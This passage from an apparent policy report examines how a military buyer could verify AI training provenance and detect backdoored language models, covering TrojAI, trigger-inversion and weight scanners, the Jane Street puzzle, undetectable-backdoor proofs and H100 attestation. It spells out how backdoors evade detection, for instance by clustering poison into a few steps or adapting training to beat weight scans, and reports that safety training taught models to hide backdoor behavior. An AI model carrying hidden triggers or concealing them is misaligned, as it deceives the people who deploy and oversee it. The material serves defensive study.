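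Another option is to keep the weights from every training step, without the optimizer state, but only for a short time. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed this kind of rolling window. For a model with 405 billion weights, 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. A checker would normally have to ask about a step before its weights were deleted, and the army usually becomes a customer long after that.

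Storing a fine-tuning run takes much less space if the run changes only a small part of the model. For a run of a million steps that trained about 25 million weights, Su and colleagues estimated that saving every step would take 90.6 tebibytes (about 100 terabytes), and saving every 2,000th step would take 46.5 gibibytes (about 50 gigabytes).

### Chip logs and proof-of-training-data

A supplier could provide a perfect set of checkpoints and still have trained the real model somewhere else. To detect this, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each accelerator's firmware log a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. The chips' owner would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints, and would have to produce one that explains each logged hash. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for tampering,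 and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Shavit designed his scheme for international agreements. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide and have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The scheme was only a design, and it depends on chipmakers writing the logging firmware. It also doesn't cover small runs, so it would miss the integrator's fine-tuning.

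The design needs a way to tell a real transcript from a fake, and Choi and colleagues developed one called proof-of-training-data. The trainer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to generate both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example would change both, so an attacker can't choose the starting weights or the order to steer the model.

A model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, and the effect fades as training goes on. The checker then measures this effect at each checkpoint, using a 1% sample of the data the model is supposed to have just seen. Made-up checkpoints don't show the effect, and a glued run shows no trace of the earlier data. The checker also looks for sudden jumps in the weights and re-runs the suspicious stretches.

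The main experiment used a model with 124 million weights, and further checks covered published models with up to 1 billion. The new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting re-runs. They detected the glued and blended runs and gave a good estimate of how much data the trainer had secretly left out.

These proofs are weaker against secretly added data, because the checker can't test for text it doesn't know about. Re-running a stretch of training can expose the addition, but Choi and colleagues say the protocol can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, which would have fit into a single step of Choi and colleagues' main experiment (18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each).

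### Newer ways to re-run training

If the rounding could be controlled, a re-run would match exactly and the checker could go back to comparing hashes. A hash of the weights takes 32 bytes, so hashes for all 500,000 steps would take 16 megabytes. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed recording the rounding decisions during training so that the checker can repeat them on its own hardware. But for the fine-tuning job above, Su and colleagues calculate that this record would take about 1,149 times as much storage as their own method, or more than 50 terabytes.

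A supplier can instead force its GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6–8.2% to training time for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The increase would be far larger with some of the methods developers use to divide larger models among GPUs.

Su and colleagues accept that re-runs won't match and measure the difference more carefully, by comparing gradients (the numbers that determine the next update) instead of the distance between weights. They ran honest training on ten kinds of GPU to see how much the gradients normally differ, then rejected anything well outside that range. None of their attacks passed this check, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. Checking 5% of the intervals increased the computation by 14.3%.

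But a supplier that cheats in only one interval has a 95% chance that nobody will check that interval. To discourage cheating, Su and colleagues would have the supplier put down a deposit, about $493 in their example, and forfeit it if caught. This might deter a company that wants to save on computing, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check training while it runs. A program runs alongside the job and records, at every step, a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state. It picks about 1% of the steps at random and repeats them almost immediately on the same machine, so the trainer doesn't need an archive of checkpoints. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

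The program detected nearly all the added, removed and swapped data at levels that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. However, these changes were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch. If a supplier tampers with *k* steps and the program repeats a share *p* of all steps, the chance of repeating at least one bad step is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, 250 documents in 250 separate steps give a 92% chance of detection. If the attacker puts them all in ten steps, the chance falls to about 10%. It's unclear whether ten steps would be enough to train a backdoor into the model.

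The method also assumes that the supplier can't alter or imitate the checking program, even though the program runs on the supplier's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to make this difficult, and they describe a purely cryptographic version that would be slower. The scrambling is probably good enough for research leaderboards, which they built it for, but it seems like weak protection against a state.

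### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a supplier can convince a buyer that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. To prove training, the supplier first publishes commitments to its data and weights, which, like hashes, stop it from changing either afterwards. It then proves that each update followed from the committed data and weights. If the proof covers every step, the supplier can't add, drop or swap any data without being caught, and the buyer doesn't have to re-run anything. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), suppliers can combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for the whole run.

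Proving how a model was trained still takes far too long for large base models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes of proving per training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. Fine-tuning a small adapter is faster to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA proved one such step on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take about three days, which an integrator might accept for an important contract. Half a million steps would take four years, and longer if every weight were updated.

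The integrator would need a proof of the kind described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which connects the finished model to a public starting model, a declared procedure and a committed dataset. However, existing systems convert the training to a simpler kind of arithmetic, so they prove a close approximation of what the GPU calculated.

Some proofs with "training" in their name don't cover the training data. In Liang and colleagues' method, the supplier commits to a finished model, an auditor picks some text, and the supplier proves how well the model scores on it. The main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The proof is useful for a hosted model, but an army that has the weights can run the test itself, and the score doesn't show where the model came from. ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), is closer to what a defense buyer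 needs because the supplier proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can later ask questions about either one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs for frontier models are possible. They would record hashes during training, use an auditor's device to monitor the network traffic between machines, and prove only randomly chosen steps. They estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months to build and would slow training by less than 10%, whereas an earlier estimate of the overhead was around 500,000 times. But they haven't built it, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or the mixture-of-experts models that many developers now use.

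### Training inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a job in an area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and can attest to the code running there. A supplier could train a model in such an area and give the buyer a signed report covering the code, the data hashes and the resulting weights. The buyer would check the signature instead of repeating the training. This check should catch a swapped dataset or altered training code, as long as the hardware's protections haven't been broken.

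Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three systems of this type. Atlas uses protected areas on Intel processors and writes each training step to a permanent log. Laminator produces signed statements about how a model was trained and how it behaves. AICert uses a security chip that measures the software as the machine starts, and it links the settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights. AICert supports only fine-tuning, in one fixed software package. All three avoid re-running the training, but the buyer has to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas.

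### What the supplier has to reveal

The methods differ as much in what they demand of the supplier as in what they cost:

| Method | Largest test | What the checker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof-of-learning | 4 billion weights, in Su and colleagues' comparison | Data, settings and checkpoints for the chosen intervals |
| Shavit's chip logs | None | Access to chips, hashed transcripts and a secure place to check them |
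| Proof-of-training-data | 1 billion weights | All the data, the code and the checkpoints |
| Recorded rounding | 4 billion weights, in Su and colleagues' cost estimate | Everything needed to repeat the training, plus the rounding record |
| Su and colleagues' gradient check | 4 billion weights, training a small part | The full dataset, the starting model and the chosen checkpoints |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion weights | The certificate and starting state, and the data for some checks |
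| Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion weights, one fine-tuning step | The commitments and the proof |
| Protected hardware | Fine-tuning, with AICert | The signed report and the hashes |

The methods that reveal the least about a developer's data and code either cost the most or rely on trusting a chipmaker. Most of the others would require the developer to show that material, which it guards from competitors, to the army or someone working for it.

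Inspectors with security clearances could get around much of this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet. They suggest, for example, re-running part of the work in a data center that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also favors checking on isolated machines for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature.

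Lawfare argues for inspection by code rather than by people. An inspector who sees a competitor's trade secrets can't be made to forget them, but both sides can examine every byte of a checking program to make sure that it keeps only what it needs. A security clearance doesn't solve this because it covers government secrets, so the developer would want a separate confidentiality agreement and perhaps a say in who inspects.

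These proposals are mostly about rival states, which have far more reason to distrust each other than an American army and an American developer do. For the army and the developer, inspectors with security clearances could probably provide the secrecy that zero-knowledge proofs would. They could also interview staff and ask about clusters that don't appear in any record. But they would still need the hashes and checkpoints saved during training. Without those, they would see only what the developer chose to show them. One headquarters couldn't justify such a visit, but DoD could inspect a base model once on behalf of every office that buys it.

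The army has a simpler option for the fine-tuning. It already owns the documents, so it could have the integrator's staff do the work on an army cluster while army technicians hash the files and keep the logs. The integrator would have to bring its training code, and the army would have to review it.

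## The TrojAI program and tests of a delivered model

When a supplier has no training records, or won't share them, the army can only examine the model itself. The main government attempt to measure how well that works was TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the program in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The last test rounds were in late 2024. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), concludes that buyers can reduce the threat from backdoors but can't be certain that a model has none.

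IARPA had a buyer much like the army in mind, one that gets a model without seeing the data behind it.

### How NIST scored the teams

NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for the program, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into rounds. In each round, research teams practiced on a public set of models and then submitted a backdoor detector. NIST ran the detector on hidden models, using machines cut off from the internet, so that the researchers couldn't inspect those models by hand. The detector had to give the probability that each model had a backdoor.

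At first, the main score was cross entropy. The penalty for one model is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave the right answer. A detector that always outputs 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, the penalty is 2.3, and at 99.9% it is 6.9, although a buyer would reject the model either way. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the large penalties.

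The program later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. ROC-AUC is fairer for comparing teams but less useful for a purchase, because the army has one model and nothing to rank it against. It needs a cutoff score and has to know how many clean models the cutoff would wrongly flag.

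Scores also depended on the attack. In a round on models that detect malicious Android apps, an existing trojan detection method scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger.

The TrojAI rounds included 6,790 image classifiers but only 194 large language models, the biggest with 9 billion weights. One language-model round had just 12 hidden models, so a single mistake changed a detector's accuracy by 8 percentage points. TrojAI's results therefore provide more evidence about the notional targeting system than about the headquarters assistant.

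### Searching for the trigger

The most successful approach in the competition was trigger inversion, which works backward from a model's behavior to an input that might set off a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early example for image classifiers, looks for a small change that makes the classifier assign pictures of any kind to one class. If a classifier sorts vehicles into ten types, getting it to label every picture "truck" should require changing much of each image. If a patch of a few pixels is enough, the patch is probably a trigger.

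Searching for a trigger is much harder in text than in images. A program can adjust a pixel gradually and check whether the result improves, but in text it has to swap whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models.

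False positives were a problem throughout the program. When a detector finds a patch that causes errors, the cause may be a backdoor or a weakness that arose without tampering. For example, a model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker could exploit that too. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. The distinction affects whether the army should suspect the supplier, but either a backdoor or a natural trojan is a reason not to field the model.

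The teams also found that a detector built for one type of AI often failed on another. When they ran TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because those methods can miss a lot.

### Reading the weights and internal activity

The other main approach in TrojAI was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had clean models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

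*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a recent test of this type, which uses the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary by how suspicious it looks. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. However, the two models had only about 360 million weights each. The test also failed in all 16 cases where the attacker adapted the training to the part of the model that the test scans. Evading the test did not weaken the backdoor, which still worked every time in the eight models that used random noise as a decoy.

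Researchers can also look at a model's activity while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports on models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switches the language from English to French or German. Certain internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, which a buyer would not.

Knowing what the backdoor does may not help much either. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a similar backdoor through an 8-billion-weight model. Until late in the network, tests of which language the model was processing classified the triggered text as English, so a defender looking for signs of French would have missed it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known bad behavior to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors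 but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner

The most practical detector for language models so far comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid the enormous search by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. Models memorize some of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

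1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever comes next, using 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples.
2. It picks out fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
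4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions to see whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to set off a backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, one token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The team tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time.

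Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing detectors on some of the models with the fixed-sentence backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, and ICLScan checks how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each one caught:

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
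| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The two competing methods, BAIT and ICLScan, both did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT is based on the assumption that the backdoor always produces the same output, and ICLScan had to be given that output in advance.

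Microsoft's scanner also relies on assumptions. It needs the weights, so it can't check a hosted model. It is designed for fixed triggers, but an attacker could use one that depends on context or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that backdoors with open-ended outputs are harder to reconstruct and that the scanner is no "silver bullet". The scanner's last step needs a way to measure bad behavior. The team had one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and the army would need a third for, say, misleading intelligence summaries. The team added all the tested backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned web pages from the base model's training data in the same way.

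Other new methods find less but could still help an analyst. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The test ranked phrases such as "deploy" first. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an analyst narrow the search for the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

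### A contest with 671-billion-weight models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each, far bigger than those in any of these experiments. Contestants could download all three, along with a warm-up model with about 7 billion weights.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant's blog post, gives the organizers' results. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the full trigger for the first large model. Nobody fully identified the triggers for the other two large models. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. A tester would be unlikely to include such a board in a list of suspicious prompts.

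The blog post also shows how easily a tester can mistake other odd behavior for the planted backdoor. The first model wrote a login check that compared plain-text passwords when the system prompt was "Hello.", but used hashed passwords without that prompt. The contestant saw this repeatedly and reasonably suspected a backdoor, but it wasn't the one Jane Street had planted.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two contestants made more progress on the warm-up model. The first method they borrowed from Microsoft's paper, a search for recurring fragments, found nothing useful. They then subtracted the original public model's weights from the suspect model's, scaled up the difference and added it back. The resulting model began writing out the golden ratio in words. They searched for inputs that produced this output in the suspect model and found phrases containing "pi".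 The real trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

The pair used a similar method on the large models and found inputs that caused strange repetition. The same search failed on the original model, which seemed to confirm the result, but their answer was wrong for at least the first large model.

This kind of comparison could help the army if the developer supplies a signed copy of the base model, because any backdoor the integrator added must be in the difference. Reese and colleagues likewise found that backdoors were much easier to detect when all the models in a round came from one clean source model. But a backdoor already in the base model would cancel out in the subtraction.

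### The proof that some backdoors can't be found

Better detectors may not fully solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain backdoors. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the secret key.

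"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to hide a backdoor from testers who can only run the model. The attacker adds a component that reads part of each input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. However, someone who can examine the network may notice the extra component.

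The stronger result holds even when testers have everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the next layer is trained. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by altering an input slightly, while the numbers look like ordinary noise to everyone else. For the main example, random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. Cryptographers believe it is, because an efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades.

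In this second attack, the attacker uses the agreed data and training procedure and tampers only with the randomness, so a full record of the data wouldn't reveal anything wrong. Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data would help because it stops the trainer from choosing the starting weights.

The stronger proof doesn't cover the language models that DoD buys. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to them, using triggers hidden in normal-looking text, but the extension depends on further assumptions, including a method for hiding those triggers. For now, these results are a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor, but they don't show that anyone has put such a backdoor in a real model.

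### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can sometimes stop a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a model is meant to calculate a linear function *f*, for which *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). If *x* may contain a trigger, the buyer can pick a random *r*, run the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtract the second output from the first. Both inputs look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. Later work by Goldwasser and others developed this idea, and Reese and colleagues credit that work with showing that removal might be practical where detection isn't.

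The trick relies on a known mathematical rule for the right answer, but no such rule exists for summarizing an intelligence report.

TrojAI held removal rounds in 2024 and scored teams on how much of the backdoor they eliminated and how much of the model's normal ability survived. The methods reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved. Treatment can also degrade a model that had no backdoor. More safety training isn't reliable either. In a 2024 experiment by Anthropic and others, backdoors survived it, and training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the model to hide the backdoor behavior better. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors through the internal mechanisms they share with a dummy backdoor. A buyer that can't clear a model can still restrict what the model does and monitor it.

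Another reply to the theorem is that attackers who rely on poisoned data can't achieve this level of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, meaning the responses that the model learns to give. For the attack to work, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the same number of labeled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the attacker's model is wrong on at most 5% of triggered inputs and 5% of normal ones, the defender's copy will be wrong on at most 5% overall. In experiments on four models with 7–9 billion weights, when the rule was too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker couldn't install it either.

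The defender needs examples of the trigger. The army wouldn't have any at delivery, but it might after an incident, and it could then use them to recognize new versions of the trigger. Kaneko's proof covers only reconstructing the rule for triggers, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to someone who edits the weights directly, as an insider at the compression firm could.

Banerjee and Aarne think that tests that only run the model are inadequate for national security, and that even examining the weights is very difficult at frontier scale. They want a new government research program on detecting subverted models. That seems justified, since TrojAI is over and its language-model rounds were so small. Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before critical use, and that they combine testing with provenance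 checks.

### Comparing a model with its possible ancestors

Tests can give firmer answers about where a model came from. Jane Street didn't tell contestants what it had built its puzzle models from. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that one contestant still worked out that the large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3 and matched the warm-up model to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

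A matching size and layout is only a clue, because anyone can train a new model with the same design. Matching weights are much better evidence, because two separate training runs would never produce hundreds of billions of identical numbers by chance. The pair who worked on the warm-up model found that the large models differed from DeepSeek-V3 only in certain attention layers, which control how a model relates parts of its input to each other. This was an easy case, though, because Jane Street had apparently not tried to disguise the weights.

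The army's file would be harder to check because compression alters nearly every weight. The technicians could instead calculate the correlation between corresponding tables of weights in the two models. For two unrelated tables of 10 million random numbers, the correlation would typically be about 0.0003 (one divided by the square root of 10 million). Rounding the weights to four bits should leave the correlation between a model and its ancestor close to 1. A dishonest seller could shuffle the units within each layer, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's behavior. The technicians would then have to match up the units before comparing the weights.

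If the model is hosted, DoD can compare only outputs. Suppose it measures how often the suspect model picks the same next word as DeepSeek's model over thousands of prompts, and does the same for 99 models known to be unrelated. If the suspect is also unrelated, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest match. But if DoD repeats this test for 50 banned models, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Keeping that chance near 1% would take about 5,000 unrelated models. Comparing outputs is therefore better for deciding which suppliers to question than for proving a violation. Heavy retraining could also hide a real relationship, and this calculation doesn't show how often that would happen.

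### Help with enforcing the DeepSeek ban

DoD could use these tests to check the "ancestors" entry in an AIBOM. It could build a library of DeepSeek's published weights and compare every delivered model with them, which would probably catch a renamed DeepSeek model. One office could do this for all of DoD, and the comparison needs far less computing than searching for a backdoor. DoD might need one of the ban's research or evaluation waivers to keep the library.

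A negative result would be much weaker evidence than a positive one, because DoD can compare weights only with models it has. The library also needs to be thorough enough to include modified versions of models. DeepSeek's version of Llama would closely match Meta's original, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that the model was American. Only a comparison with DeepSeek's own release would reveal the extra training.

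Comparing weights wouldn't expose a new model trained from scratch on R1's output. The two models might write similar text, but they could also do so if both learned from the same web pages, or if R1's writing had spread across the web. A comparison also can't show who did the later training. If a Chinese contractor had fine-tuned an American model and never published the result, the weights would still point to the American original.

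## How an NVIDIA H100 reports the firmware it runs

The army can check the chips that run a model, which tests on the model's weights don't cover, through attestation, a signed report of the chips' firmware. On NVIDIA's H100, attestation is part of confidential computing, which runs jobs in protected areas called trusted execution environments (TEEs). Even the machine's operators aren't supposed to be able to read or change these areas.

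NVIDIA publishes general descriptions of the system but keeps most of the firmware and specifications closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together a fuller account from experiments, patents and remarks by NVIDIA engineers. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, appeared at the MLSys conference in 2026.

### From a fused key to a signed report

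Three small processors inside the H100, which NVIDIA calls engines, do most of the work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the signature on the firmware for the next engine.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up and manages the GPU. It takes commands from the driver, the software on the server that operates the GPU, and agrees on encryption keys with it.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) appears to switch on the protected mode and produce the attestation report. It also decrypts incoming data and checks it for tampering.

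The report is the last of six steps:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip. Every GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it later.
2. When the GPU powers up, it runs boot code that is fixed in the chip. This code checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip checks it too.
3. The driver passes the GSP's firmware to the FSP, which checks the signature on the first part and starts it. That part then checks and loads the rest.
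4. The GPU combines its fused secret with hashes of certain firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key.
5. The GPU uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
6. When a user asks for a report, the GPU signs it with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or a setting, and also gives the driver and firmware versions.

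The army needs the report as well as the signature checks, because an old firmware version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. The report shows which approved version is running.

Five certificates connect the report to NVIDIA. The first is NVIDIA's root certificate, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the system that gives the chips their identities, the individual GPU and its attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver supplies the others. Someone who controlled the driver could supply a false root, so the checking software replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy.

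### One check on the army's server

When the server arrives, technicians who want to check the first of its eight GPUs have to turn on confidential mode. The server's CPU also needs its own TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, because NVIDIA's system can't work without one. An army that wants these checks should therefore specify a suitable CPU in the contract.

The checking software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a protected area that works like a separate computer inside the server. It proceeds as follows:

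1. It generates a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU with the request. An attacker can't reply with an old report, because the old report would contain a different number.
2. It collects the five certificates, checks their signatures and asks NVIDIA's servers whether the company has revoked any of them.
3. It checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
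4. It reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. It downloads NVIDIA's file of reference values for each and checks the signatures on those files through a separate chain of certificates.
5. It compares the hashes in the report with the reference values. If they all match, the technicians can let the GPU start work.

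NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a separate result for each part of the check, so the technicians can see whether a failure came from the nonce, a missing reference file or the hashes. They then repeat the process for the other seven GPUs. NVIDIA provides a similar check for the switches that connect the GPUs.

Suppose seven GPUs pass but the eighth's hashes don't match. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the GPU may be in a mode for software developers, or the driver or VBIOS may be an unsupported version. The technicians should restart the GPU in normal production mode and check both versions.

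A repair can also cause a mismatch. On some GPUs of the H100's generation, known as Hopper, NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels so that the GPU can stay in use. This changes the hashes, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate. If the army's custody log includes repairs, the technicians can quickly check whether one could explain the mismatch.

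If the mismatch persists in production mode with supported versions, NVIDIA advises the user to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes. The software lists which records differ, but a hash can't show what changed or who changed it. It would be better for the army to keep the GPU for examination than to send it straight back to the distributor, since someone there might have tampered with it.

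### Checking without an internet connection

The headquarters has no internet connection, but the usual check gets the reference values and the list of revoked certificates from NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that compares the hashes on the user's own machine but still contacts NVIDIA for the reference values and the list. Intel has a verifier that can also work locally, but it too gets this information from NVIDIA.

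The reference values are easier to supply. They are signed files, so a courier can bring them on a drive, and NVIDIA's software can read them from local storage. Each new driver or firmware version needs its own file, which should arrive with the update.

NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* explains that the software keeps a stored revocation answer only until a time limit set by the user or the next update time in the answer, whichever comes first. A courier would therefore have to bring in new answers regularly. If the courier is late, the technicians must either treat a healthy GPU as unchecked or accept an outdated answer. With an outdated answer, they could miss that NVIDIA has withdrawn a driver version, which it does by revoking the certificate for that version's reference file.

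NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores reference values and revocation answers on the customer's site and is meant partly for networks cut off from the internet. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also allows a local store while blocking general internet access. So the check can work at the headquarters, but only if NVIDIA cooperates and the army keeps the stored data up to date.

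Using a local store also gives NVIDIA less information. Under license terms that NVIDIA (2026) last modified in September, the company may collect a user's IP address and information that identifies each GPU. Together, these could reveal where a military user keeps particular chips. The terms list the GPU's "identity key pair" as part of this information, although the secret half should never leave the chip. The wording is probably just imprecise, but a defense buyer should ask about it. Commercial use of the system also requires a paid license.

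The army should try each firmware update on one spare GPU first. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company doesn't support downgrading to version 1.7.1 or earlier of the Hopper firmware package after a user installs version 1.8.0 or later.

### How much the researchers had to infer

Gu and colleagues couldn't read the firmware inside the GPU, so they watched the GPU's communications with the server. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and used modified software libraries to observe the closed parts. They compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but at the time its confidential mode worked with only one GPU per virtual machine.

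Some basic facts remain uncertain. The order in which the engines start comes from an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum. In a conference talk, NVIDIA said that the FSP sets up the protected mode and performs attestation, but its patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security, since both engines are inside the part of the chip that users have to trust anyway. An outside auditor, though, would first have to find out which engine to examine.

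The team also tested a firewall that hides the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings, from the rest of the server. They read all of the roughly 4.2 million register positions. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. The firewall clearly works, but NVIDIA doesn't document what those 1,042 positions are for, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why they remain visible.

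The rest of the study looked at data moving between the CPU's protected area and the GPU's. This data passes through ordinary memory that an attacker in control of the server can read and change, so NVIDIA has to encrypt or sign it. The team found six routes:

| Route | What an attacker in control of the server could do |
| --- | --- |
| Commands to the GSP | Read the unencrypted labels around each command, and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands |
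| Memory transfers through the GSP | Estimate the size of a transfer from the time it takes |
| Reports of memory errors | See when an error occurs, which is a low risk |
| Shared CPU and GPU memory management | Alter the queue of commands for SEC2, although SEC2 should reject any command with an invalid signature |
| Erasing GPU memory | Watch the erase commands and alter the signals that report their completion |
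| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The last route carries the model's weights and the users' data, so it matters most to a buyer. Gu and colleagues could see that the CUDA software obtained encryption keys, but they had to speculate about how it used them.

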